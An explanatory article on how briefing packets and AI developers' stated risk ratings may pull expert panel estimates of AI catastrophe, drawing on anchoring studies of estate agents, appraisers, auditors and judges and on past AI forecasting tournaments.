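# How briefing materials and developers' own figures affect panel estimates of AI risk

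## What do risk panels receive, and when should it move their estimates?

A risk panel is a group of forecasters or domain experts who each estimate how likely some harm is. An organiser then combines their estimates into one figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the nuclear power industry commonly uses expert estimates because some accidents are too rare to calculate a rate from records. Panels on artificial intelligence (AI) face a harder version of this problem because the catastrophes they estimate have never happened. Some proposals would also have panels re-estimate the risk levels that AI companies state for their own models. In both roles, panelists read material beforehand that may change their estimates.

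A current example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a body that studies forecasting methods, has run since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. Alongside them sat 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. A survey goes out roughly every month with five or six questions, and an expert earns about $167 for completing it. The median expert spent 44 minutes per survey, or some eight minutes a question. (The timer stops when a panelist leaves the page to look something up, so the true figure is higher.)

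The survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance that AI causes such an event at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

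### What a packet holds

A briefing packet is everything the organisers give panelists to read before or while they estimate. LEAP's packet contains only the text of each question, the rules for later judging the answers, and past values of the quantity where they exist. Other packets are much longer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people worried about it spent eight weeks on background materials, forecasts and discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. A packet about a particular AI model could also include earlier panels' forecasts, results of tests on the model, the developer's argument that the model is safe enough, and the developer's figure. The developer's figure is the risk level the company itself states, either as a number or as a rating such as "low".

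Even the thin packet can matter a good deal, most plainly through its definitions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's figure was 0.3% by 2030, but the two panels defined catastrophe differently. The MIT panel's threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains, whereas LEAP's is above 800 million deaths. In the same survey, LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance to a catastrophe on that scale and a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, though either could be reported as an AI disaster.

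A question's wording can also mislead people who read the results. One LEAP question asked panelists to predict which scenario of AI progress the panel would say in 2030 had occurred. Critics objected that the answers don't translate directly into the probability of each scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its text, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Panels also receive background numbers. For a question on the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, LEAP showed its panelists a baseline of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the original baseline but only a little over four times the revised one. Nobody tested whether panelists would have given a higher forecast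 if they had seen the revised baseline.

Not every panel receives a packet. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI models, each of which chooses its own web searches and sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). In September 2026, the panel's median estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the human experts' figure. Because the two groups differ in both their forecasters and their reading, the gap doesn't measure the effect of a packet.

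### What developers disclose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports, in which a developer makes its case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose. According to the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, each part opens with a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about. It then describes what the current models can do and how they behave, and makes numbered claims with evidence under each, such as experience with earlier models or the findings of pre-release tests.

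The next report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, roughly the risk that a model does serious damage on its own initiative, from "very low" to "low". Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company's reason was recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic's claims together lead to "very low", but that the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain of them.

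These are coarse verbal ratings, not probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in April 2026, "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview. A panel that saw only "very low" would have missed the increase Anthropic reported. The wording can also differ when the assessed risk does not. The system card (the technical document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at first had "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June.

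It is also unclear what the rating measures. According to Mowshowitz, the August report defines risk as the total catastrophic harm expected after safeguards are applied. It splits this total into parts and treats each part as the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. A "low" result could therefore mean a tiny chance of an enormous harm or a larger chance of a lesser one. LEAP's question is about the probability that any AI system causes one specified event by a given year. Anthropic's "low" and LEAP's 2% would therefore describe different quantities even if both were numbers.

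No developer appears to have published a numeric estimate of catastrophic risk for a particular model. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but that estimate concerns AI in general and is compatible with a "low" rating for the models of mid-2026. xAI and Magic rely on numbers more than other companies do, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies. Those numbers are benchmark scores, though, which measure what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that company frameworks across the industry set thresholds for capabilities but none for the risk itself. They contrast this with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

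An organiser who wants to show a panel the developer's risk estimate therefore has only a word to show at present, rather than a number. Each panelist will translate that word into a number differently unless the organiser asks the developer for a number or at least a band. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme whose likelihood bands span whole orders of magnitude, which may be as much precision as anyone can honestly offer here.

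### Information or bias

Suppose a developer did submit an estimate well below the panel's own, and the panel lowered its estimate after seeing it. This would be a packet effect, meaning a change in the panel's estimate caused only by a change in its packet. Whether the change was a mistake would depend on why the panel made it.

A panel has good reason to move its estimates toward a developer's figures, because developers know things that outsiders do not. Anthropic's staff work every day with an internal model, "Model 2", that the company has no plans to release, and the company redacts passages from the public versions of some of its reports. An outside reviewer may see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among the evidence METR received.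 A panel without such access can still learn something from a figure based on it. If the developer's staff have read a hundred thousand transcripts and come away reassured, their low estimate is some evidence that the risk is low, even if the panel can't read the transcripts.

It is less clear how much evidence a developer's own figures provide, because developers don't know everything about their own systems. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for a large body of contractor chats for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security writer, Anthropic had not noticed and later had to revise its rating for that category.

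Panelists disagree about how much weight to give developers' claims. In 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Google DeepMind's chief executive had said that his company was close to solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) found that panelists with high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed company announcements. At least one group must have given the claim the wrong weight. The panelists' written reasons don't show whether the statement raised the high forecasts or was cited by people who already had them.

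Bias can enter in two ways. One is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate further than the number's information justifies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, along with framing effects and selection bias, among the known weaknesses of expert surveys on AI. A number from a roulette wheel carries no relevant information, so any effect it has on an estimate is anchoring. A developer's figure can move a panel through both the information it carries and anchoring, and an observer who sees only that the panel moved cannot separate the two effects.

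A developer's figure can also move a panel too far without any psychological weakness, if panelists don't ask where the figure came from. They may then count shared evidence twice. Shared evidence is evidence that the developer used to reach its figure and that also appears in the packet. In an invented example, a panel starts at 1%. The packet contains a test in which the model had many chances to sabotage its users' work and took none, and a careful reader would cut the estimate to a third because of it, to about 0.33%. The developer also started at 1% and reached 0.33% solely because of this test. If the panelists read the test, come down to 0.33%, and then treat the developer's figure as a new reason to cut by three again, they end at 0.11%, having counted the same test twice. This can happen even when nothing in the packet is false and every panelist reasons carefully about each page.

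This error is easy to make with current risk reports because they present test results and a conclusion drawn from them in the same document. A packet that excerpts a report will tend to include both.

### How much weight the figure deserves

The mathematics is simpler on a log scale, where each step is a factor of ten. From 0.01% to 0.1% is one step, and so is from 0.1% to 1%. Percentage points obscure large relative differences between small risks. For example, 1% and 0.01% are less than one point apart, yet one is a hundred times the other. Their plain average is about 0.5%, almost the same as if the lower figure were zero, while their midpoint on the log scale is 0.1%. Disagreements about AI risk are often this wide. In the 2023 collaboration, the worried group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a gap of more than two steps.

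Now let the panel and the developer each have an estimate of the same event, with errors on the log scale. The panel's estimate should be the one it reaches from the rest of the packet, before it sees the developer's figure. Write s_p for the typical size of the panel's error (its standard deviation, in factors of ten) and s_d for the developer's. Write r for the correlation between the two errors: 0 if they are unrelated, close to 1 if both parties tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Assume for the moment that neither estimate leans high or low on average. If the panel moves a share w of the distance towards the developer's figure, the squared error to expect is

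(1 − w)²·s_p² + w²·s_d² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_p·s_d

and the value of w that makes this smallest is

w = (s_p² − r·s_p·s_d) / (s_p² + s_d² − 2r·s_p·s_d).

Suppose a panel estimates a risk at 1% and a developer estimates it at 0.01%, two factors of ten lower. If the panel is typically off by one factor of ten and the developer by two, then s_p = 1 and s_d = 2. With unrelated errors, w = 1/5 = 0.2, so the panel should move a fifth of the way to the developer's figure on a log scale, to about 0.4%. This cuts the panel's estimate by more than half but reduces its typical error only from 1 to about 0.9 factors of ten.

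With r = 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the best weight for the developer's figure is zero and the panel should stay at 1%. The developer's figure is as good as it was before, but it no longer adds anything to what the panel has. The table gives other cases, all with the panel at 1% and s_p = 1.

| Developer's error s_d | Correlation r | Best weight w | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
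| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.025% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01% |

The negative weight is correct. If the panel and the developer tend to err together and the developer's errors are larger, a developer's figure far below the panel's suggests that a shared error has lowered both, so the panel should raise its estimate. In practice nobody knows r well enough to act on this, so zero is a sensible minimum for the weight. The bottom rows show that the formula does not discount a figure just because it comes from a developer. A developer that really is twice as accurate as the panel should get most or all of the weight.

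Both s_p and s_d are themselves judgements, because no AI catastrophe has occurred against which to score the panel or the developer. The spread of opinion within a panel is some guide to s_p, but it misses any errors that all the panelists share. The correlation r is a little easier to estimate because it depends partly on the packet. If the panelists have read mainly the developer's own tests, a flaw in those tests misleads both the panel and the developer, and r is high. If the developer's figure rests largely on material that the packet lacks, r is lower. The more fully a developer discloses its evidence, therefore, the less weight its overall figure deserves from a panel that has read that evidence.

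Because panelists adjust their estimates individually, the panel as a whole can move too far toward the developer's figure. Suppose each panelist, like the developer, is typically off by a factor of 100, and averaging over the panel reduces the error to a factor of ten. Suppose also that the panelists' errors are unrelated to the developer's. To make the best personal estimate, each panelist should go halfway to the developer's figure. If they all do, the panel also goes halfway and lands on 0.1%, when the best combined estimate is still 0.4%. This happens even though nobody has anchored or counted anything twice, because averaging partly cancels the panelists' own errors but not the developer's error, which they now all share.

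The formula still assumes that neither estimate is biased. A company has an interest in a low figure for its own product, but bias can also run the other way. Anthropic, for example, deliberately erred towards caution when it moved from "very low" to "low" on grounds of uncertainty. The formula corrects only for random error, so a panel must adjust for any known bias before it applies the weight. If the developer's figures are too low by a factor of ten, 0.01% becomes 0.1%, and a weight of 0.2 then moves the panel from 1% to about 0.6% instead of 0.4%. A panel that suspects a bias but is unsure of its size should also include that uncertainty in s_d. If its best guess is one factor of ten, give or take another, s_d rises from 2 to about 2.2, the weight falls to 0.17, and the combined estimate is just under 0.7%.

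## How strongly does a stated figure pull professional estimates?

People may give an interested party's figure more or less weight than it deserves, and most of the evidence on how much they give it comes from outside AI. Estate agents, appraisers, auditors and judges all make estimates after somebody with a stake in the answer has named a number.

### Measuring the pull

Psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced the anchoring index in 1995. Two groups of people see different numbers, and the index is the gap between the groups' typical estimates divided by the gap between those numbers. An index of 0 means the numbers made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes the best-known anchoring experiment, in which Amos Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune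 and then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. The index is therefore (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

For small risks the calculation should use the log scale. Write A for the numbers shown and E for the estimates that follow:

anchoring index = (log E_high − log E_low) / (log A_high − log A_low)

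Suppose one group sees 0.01% and answers 0.1%, while another sees 1% and answers 0.5%. The numbers shown differ by a factor of 100, which is two steps on the log scale, and the answers differ by a factor of five, which is about 0.7 of a step. The index is 0.7 / 2, or about 0.35.

The weight of advice needs only one group, but each person must write down an estimate before seeing the number. It is the share of the distance to the number that the person then covers:

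weight of advice = (log E_before − log E_after) / (log E_before − log A)

On a log scale where each step is a factor of ten, a panelist who starts at 1%, sees a figure of 0.01% and moves to 0.4% has moved 0.4 steps out of two, so the figure's weight is 0.2. In percentage points, the same move is 0.6 out of 0.99, so the weight is 0.61. A weight reported without its scale therefore means little when the risks are small.

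The two measures agree if the pull is uniform. Suppose everybody would have answered x without a number, and everybody moves a share w of the way from x to the number they see. The part of the answer that comes from x is the same in both groups and cancels in the subtraction, so the index equals w. In the example above, x is about 0.34%. Asking a third group that sees no number would test whether the pull is uniform. If that group's answer is far from 0.34%, one of the two numbers pulled harder than the other.

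The anchoring index measures a number's full effect on an estimate, including any part justified by the information the number provides. Only the weight beyond what is justified is bias. For example, a panel might start at 1% and see a figure of 0.01% that deserves a weight of 0.2 on a log scale. If the panel gives it a weight of 0.35, its estimate falls to about 0.2% instead of 0.4%.

### Why a number pulls at all

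Psychologists agree on the anchoring effect much more than on its cause. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pooled 2,601 results from earlier studies. On average, people who saw high numbers gave estimates 0.825 standard deviations above those of people who saw low ones. The effect stayed large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often. With a gap of this size, the average person in the high group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low group. The gap can't be converted into an anchoring index because a standard deviation measures how much people's estimates differ, so 0.825 could mean a few thousand dollars on a house price or a factor of ten on a risk estimate.

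The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start from the stated number, move away from it in steps, and stop at the first value that seems plausible. If so, people in a hurry should stop sooner and stay closer to the number. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave either twice or half the true length. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km longer after the high hints than after the low ones. People with a two-minute limit finished in about half the time the others took, but the hints did not affect their estimates significantly more. They also didn't report feeling more hurried, which weakens the test. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

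Anchoring disappeared in the two studies by Röseler and colleagues that replaced typed answers with a visual scale or a choice between two options, another result that may matter more for panels. The More-Or-Less Elicitation tool uses similar comparisons, building an estimate from a series of choices between two values. But Röseler and colleagues also changed the task in those two studies, so the answer format may not be the only reason anchoring disappeared.

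On the second explanation, the number affects what people remember. They ask themselves whether it could be right, which brings to mind evidence that fits it, and this evidence influences their estimate. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues judged that the evidence did not favour this explanation over its main competitor. By 2025, Röseler and colleagues considered it falsified because other researchers had failed to reproduce a key result. The competitor, scale distortion, holds that the number changes only how people translate their belief into a figure. Two panelists could then both believe a catastrophe is equally unlikely, while one writes 1% and the other 0.1% because they had just seen different numbers.

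People may also treat the number as a hint. A participant who knows little about a topic can reasonably suppose that the experimenter chose the number for a reason. If so, the pull should be weaker when the number is openly random, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* does report weaker or absent effects for random numbers. However, hints can't explain the experiments Bystranowski and colleagues describe, in which participants moved the prison sentences they gave towards a prosecutor's demand even though they knew it had been generated at random.

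None of these four explanations covers every result. The hint explanation is the most relevant to a developer's figure, because the figure comes from people who know something about the subject. It is also the only one that could justify part of the pull.

### Estate agents and appraisers

The experiment that most resembles a change to a briefing packet is from 1987. According to Plous, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale sent dozens of estate agents to tour one of two houses in Tucson, Arizona. Each agent had twenty minutes in the house and a ten-page packet with the details of the property, nearby sales and other houses on the market. All the packets for a given house were identical except for the listing price, which Northcraft and Neale set at one of four levels. These were the results for the house with a true appraisal of $135,000:

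| Listing price in the packet | Agents' mean appraisal | Mean price they thought reasonable to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,454 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $123,209 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $124,653 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $127,318 |

Between the lowest and highest listing prices, the appraisals rose by $14,550 while the price shown rose by $30,000, which gives an index of 0.49. The index for the reasonable purchase price is 0.53. Most of the rise in the appraisals came between the first two rows, but each average comes from only a few agents, so this may be chance.

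The agents had some reason to consider the listing price, because sellers usually know something about their houses. But an index near one half means that the listing price counted for about as much as the visit and the rest of the packet together, which seems like too much. Only one in ten agents named it among their top three considerations, so their own accounts were little help in detecting the effect. Some may have been embarrassed to admit it, but many probably hadn't noticed. Panelists' written reasons for a forecast may be just as poor a guide to whether a developer's figure influenced them.

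Later studies of property support the same conclusion. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* found an anchoring index of 67% among professional agents. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that experienced negotiators often give little weight to pricing information that is hard to work through and base their expectations on the seller's asking price instead. The same risk is plausible for a panel whose packet holds a hundred pages of test results and one simple number.

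Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, studied real sales of 8,533 foreclosed homes owned by the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. One appraiser valued each home before it went on sale. Within six months, a second appraiser, who knew the price in the sale contract, valued the same unaltered home for the buyer's lender. The second valuations were 5.7% higher on average, or 4.2% higher after adjusting for changes in local house prices. They matched the contract price to the dollar in 19.2% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the first valuations. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues estimated the difference in value at 4.2% to 8.3%.

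The appraisers who knew the price also handled the evidence differently. Appraisers value a home by choosing similar properties that sold recently, adjusting each sale price for differences, and weighting the results. Those who knew the contract price used 3.8 comparable sales on average, against 6.4 for those who didn't, and the average price of the sales they chose was more often above the contract price. They also rated the condition of the same house more favourably. They nearly always gave more weight to the expensive sales when equal weighting would have valued the home below the contract price, but rarely did so when equal weighting already reached it. Appraisers who hadn't seen the price showed no such shift in weighting around the contract price. Someone who checked only the final report would see real sales and a valuation that follows from them.

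Anchoring alone can't explain this, because it should pull estimates towards a number but not past it. Valuations averaged 1% below the contract price when appraisers didn't have it, and 4% above when they did. Appraisers who treated the price only as information would also have lowered high valuations about as readily as they raised low ones. Incentives fit the pattern better. A valuation below the contract price can force the buyer and seller to renegotiate or can kill the sale, while one above it causes no immediate trouble. Before a reform in 2009, some appraisers lost work from lenders when their valuations came in low. *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019) also found that appraisers were more likely to bias valuations for loan officers and brokers they often worked with.

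The comparison wasn't randomised either, and the two appraisals served different clients, so the 4.2% can't be read as the effect of adding one line to a packet. For AI risk panels, the study is most relevant to panelists who depend on a developer for contracts, access or future employment. They would have a reason to give estimates close to the developer's figure even if seeing it had no psychological effect on them.

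### Auditors and judges

Auditors often start from a conclusion that management has already reached, much as a panel would if it reviewed a developer's rating. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, asked auditors to judge the severity of a problem in a company's internal financial controls. Auditors who knew management's classification made judgments closer to it. The experiment's design allowed Earley and colleagues to conclude that these auditors were unable to disregard management's view, rather than deliberately relying on it.

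Management rated the problem's severity with a category rather than a number, so the experiment gives no anchoring index. This also makes it the closest parallel to what AI developers now publish, which is a word such as "low". Management's rating influenced the auditors less when they had to assess and document separately how likely the problem was to affect the accounts and how large the effect would be. An overall rating of AI risk could be split in the same way, into the probability of harm and its size.

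The influence extends beyond severity ratings to cost estimates. Mccune (2017), in *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows*, describes an experiment in which practising auditors estimated the cost of a fire at a fictional company. They had a range of possible costs and the company's own estimates, as auditors commonly do. The researchers concluded that information from management can mislead auditors as well as inform them.

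An older experiment is closer in subject to risk panels because it asked how often a rare event happens. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*, studied auditors. According to *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, they asked one group whether serious fraud by executives occurred in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 firms that the largest accounting firms audited, and asked the other group the same question with 200 in place of 10. The first group's own estimates were about a third of the second's. Dividing the log of the ratio between the estimates (3) by the log of the ratio between the stated numbers (20) gives an index of about 0.37. Max Bazerman, who repeats the exercise with his students, reports in *Judgment and Decision Making* that their estimates differ by a factor of about two, which gives an index of 0.23. He adds that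 most people say the number didn't affect them.

The largest body of experiments on professional or quasi-professional judgement concerns court decisions. Plaintiffs request damages and prosecutors request sentences, and both have an interest in the outcome. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the effect was 0.58 standard deviations (d = 0.58), so the average person who saw a number gave an answer further in its direction than about 72% of people who saw none. In studies without a control group, the effect was 0.91, perhaps because most of these compared a high number with a low one and so measured two pulls combined. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

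In one of the experiments they review, larger demands for damages led to larger awards but didn't change participants' views of how badly the plaintiff had suffered. This suggests bias, because participants who treated a large demand as legitimate evidence of worse suffering would have judged the suffering to be worse.

### What weakens the pull

The evidence on expertise is mixed, mainly because "expertise" covers both years in a profession and knowledge of the quantity being estimated. Years in a profession offer limited protection, as the estate agents show, while knowledge of the quantity seems to help more. *50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the large meta-analysis, reports smaller effects among people with more knowledge, and a new preregistered study of 1,968 people found the same. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary signs that legal expertise matters too.

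In *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021) tested 85 auditors in Switzerland and found that those who knew about biases such as anchoring were less prone to them. This doesn't show that telling a panel about anchoring would protect it, because the sample was small and auditors who know about biases probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

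Direct tests have not found that warnings reduce anchoring. Röseler and co-authors (2024) repeated three earlier studies with 657 participants in total. They found anchoring again, but it was not detectably affected by a warning, a distracting task, or how much a person enjoys hard thinking. FORRT's replication database, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists another attempt, from 2021, that found evidence against a benefit from warnings when people start from their own numbers. The large meta-analysis and its follow-up study both found smaller effects where researchers tried to reduce the bias, but not all of those efforts were warnings. The auditors who had to document likelihood and magnitude were given a different task, which probably helped them more than advice to be careful would have.

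Payment looks like an even weaker safeguard against anchoring. Across past studies, anchoring was smaller when participants had a financial incentive, but the new study of 1,968 people did not confirm this. Plous also reports that anchoring persists when people are rewarded for accuracy. An AI risk panel couldn't easily offer such a reward, because the organisers would need to know the right answer. LEAP's $167 fee is for completing a survey, not for accuracy.

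The form of the answer may matter more than the motivation behind it. *Anchoring and subjective belief distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered online experiments with 1,467 people. Some gave a single estimate, while others gave a distribution by stating how likely they thought each range of values was. The stated figure pulled the average less when people gave distributions. The first experiment, detailed in a working paper by Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), had 732 participants. All but a control group, which saw no number, first judged whether the average price of a hotel room in Rome was above or below either $134 or $546. The gap between the $134 group and the $546 group was 2.4 times as large for single estimates as for the averages of the distributions.

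However, both the high and the low number made people's distributions narrower than those of people who saw no number, and tilted them towards the number they had seen. A stated figure can therefore make people more certain as well as shift their estimate. A panel organiser might mistake the narrower distributions for a sign that the packet had informed the panelists well. The two experiments also showed that inattentive participants produced misleading distributions, which were spiky when they typed in numbers and flat when they dragged bars with a mouse.

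### Very small probabilities without feedback

Estimating house prices or damages is very different from estimating a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. Plous ran the study closest in subject between 1985 and 1987, with more than 2,000 respondents. He asked some whether the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%, then asked for their best estimate. People who had seen 1% answered lower than a group that saw no number, and people who had seen 90% or 99% answered higher. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about them made a clear difference. Nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, has no past frequency from which to calculate a rate. But the respondents were not professional forecasters, and the lowest number they saw was 1%, which is where many estimates of AI risk begin.

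Below 1%, it matters whether people adjust in percentage points or in factors of ten, because halfway from 1% to 0.01% is about 0.5% in points but 0.1% in factors. The estate agents' appraisals don't show which is more realistic, because the listing prices spanned only 25% and the two scales give nearly the same result over so small a range (the index is 0.49 in dollars and 0.54 on the log scale). The figures in the fraud experiment spanned a factor of 20, so it could distinguish the scales better. If the auditors' answers had been 15 and 45 per 1,000, the index would be 0.37 on the log scale but only 0.16 in ordinary units.

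The same uncertainty affects how much a developer could gain from an extreme figure. If panelists think in points, a figure of one in a billion would move them hardly any further than 0.01% would, because both are practically zero. If they think in factors, moving halfway to one in a billion would take them from 1% to about 0.0003%. An extreme figure might also make them stop believing the developer. In some of the legal experiments, an absurdly high demand for damages backfired, while in others it still raised the award. In the studies that Plous reviews, absurd numbers, such as a temperature of 558 degrees for San Francisco, influenced estimates as much as plausible ones. The researchers concluded that the pull grows with the distance to the number up to a point and then levels off.

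If the indices from other professions, which range from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, carried over on the log scale, a panel that started at 1% would move to between 0.4% and 0.04% after seeing a figure of 0.01%. A drop to 0.4% would match the example in which the developer's figure deserved a weight of 0.2, and nearly all of any further drop would be bias.

A stated figure may well pull estimates more strongly in AI than in these professions. Knowledge of a quantity reduces anchoring, and nobody has direct knowledge of how often AI causes catastrophes. Estate agents were susceptible even though they learn what houses sell for. Forecasters of AI catastrophe get no such feedback, so they never find out whether a developer's figure made their estimate better or worse.

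Other differences suggest a weaker pull. In most of the experiments, people saw the number before they had formed a view, whereas many AI risk panelists have held an opinion for years and have recorded it in earlier surveys. Some panelists also distrust developers enough to discount any figure they supply. These panelists could err in the opposite direction, giving the figure less weight than it deserves.

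## Did published figures pull past panels on AI risk?

People who estimate AI risk have often seen other people's figures first, although apparently never a developer's figure for its own model. Nobody knows how much those figures changed their estimates, because no organiser kept a comparison group that hadn't seen the figures. Some commentators have drawn conclusions from how close a panel's estimates came to the published figures, and others from how far away they ended, but neither method works without a comparison group.

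### The 2022 tournament and its list of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. They estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and worked in teams to refine their forecasts and write down their reasons. For AI, "extinction" meant AI killing everyone or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median estimate of that risk by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

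The documentation for the AI question listed earlier forecasts. A reader of the tournament's report counted seven: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the 1 in 10, and Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the 5% figures. Both were estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without extinction. An expert who fully agreed with them should therefore have given a lower figure for extinction.

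Even a list this short is easy to get wrong. The lowest figure in Hadshar's table of earlier forecasts is 0.0005%, from a writer named Fodor, but the lowest in the reader's count is 0.05%. Written as a proportion, 0.05% is 0.0005, so somebody probably added a percent sign by mistake. In a briefing packet, that error would make the most sceptical forecast look a hundred times lower than it was.

The same reader suspected that the list had anchored the experts. Four of its seven figures are 5%, and the experts' median was 3%. In this reader's view, experts hesitate to give estimates far from the numbers they are shown, while superforecasters have more practice at resisting them.

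But the experts may have agreed with the list before they read it. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Most of the listed forecasts came from the same movement, and someone who had followed its debates for years could well have answered "about 5%" without seeing the list. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, made a related point that the tournament's wording had less room to affect the experts because most of them already held considered views. Another commenter there noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

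The individual answers are also evidence against a strong pull, which would have bunched them together. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 are spread roughly evenly on a log scale between 0.1% and near certainty. The middle of that range on the log scale is about 3%, so the median is where such a wide spread would put it and doesn't indicate a cluster around 5%. A weak pull could easily go undetected in this spread.

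The same experts' estimates for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, far more than their estimates for 2100. The earlier AI forecasts in Hadshar's table all run to 2070 or later, so participants may have had no published figure to anchor their 2030 estimates. The table could have narrowed the answers for 2100, but there are other possible explanations for the difference. Very small probabilities can differ more on a log scale, because no estimate can go above 100%, and people who agree about the risk over the century can still disagree about how soon it starts.

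### The superforecasters' lower answer

The same list may have affected the superforecasters too, even though they ended at 0.38%, about a thirteenth of 5%. Their estimate shows that the list didn't determine the answer, but nobody knows what they would have said without it.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the list acted like a single figure of 5%, and that everybody moved the same share of the way towards it on a log scale. The medians without the list can then be worked out backwards for any assumed share:

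| Share of the way moved towards 5% | Experts' median without the list | Superforecasters' median without the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.38% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 2.1% | 0.07% |
| 0.6 | 1.4% | 0.008% |

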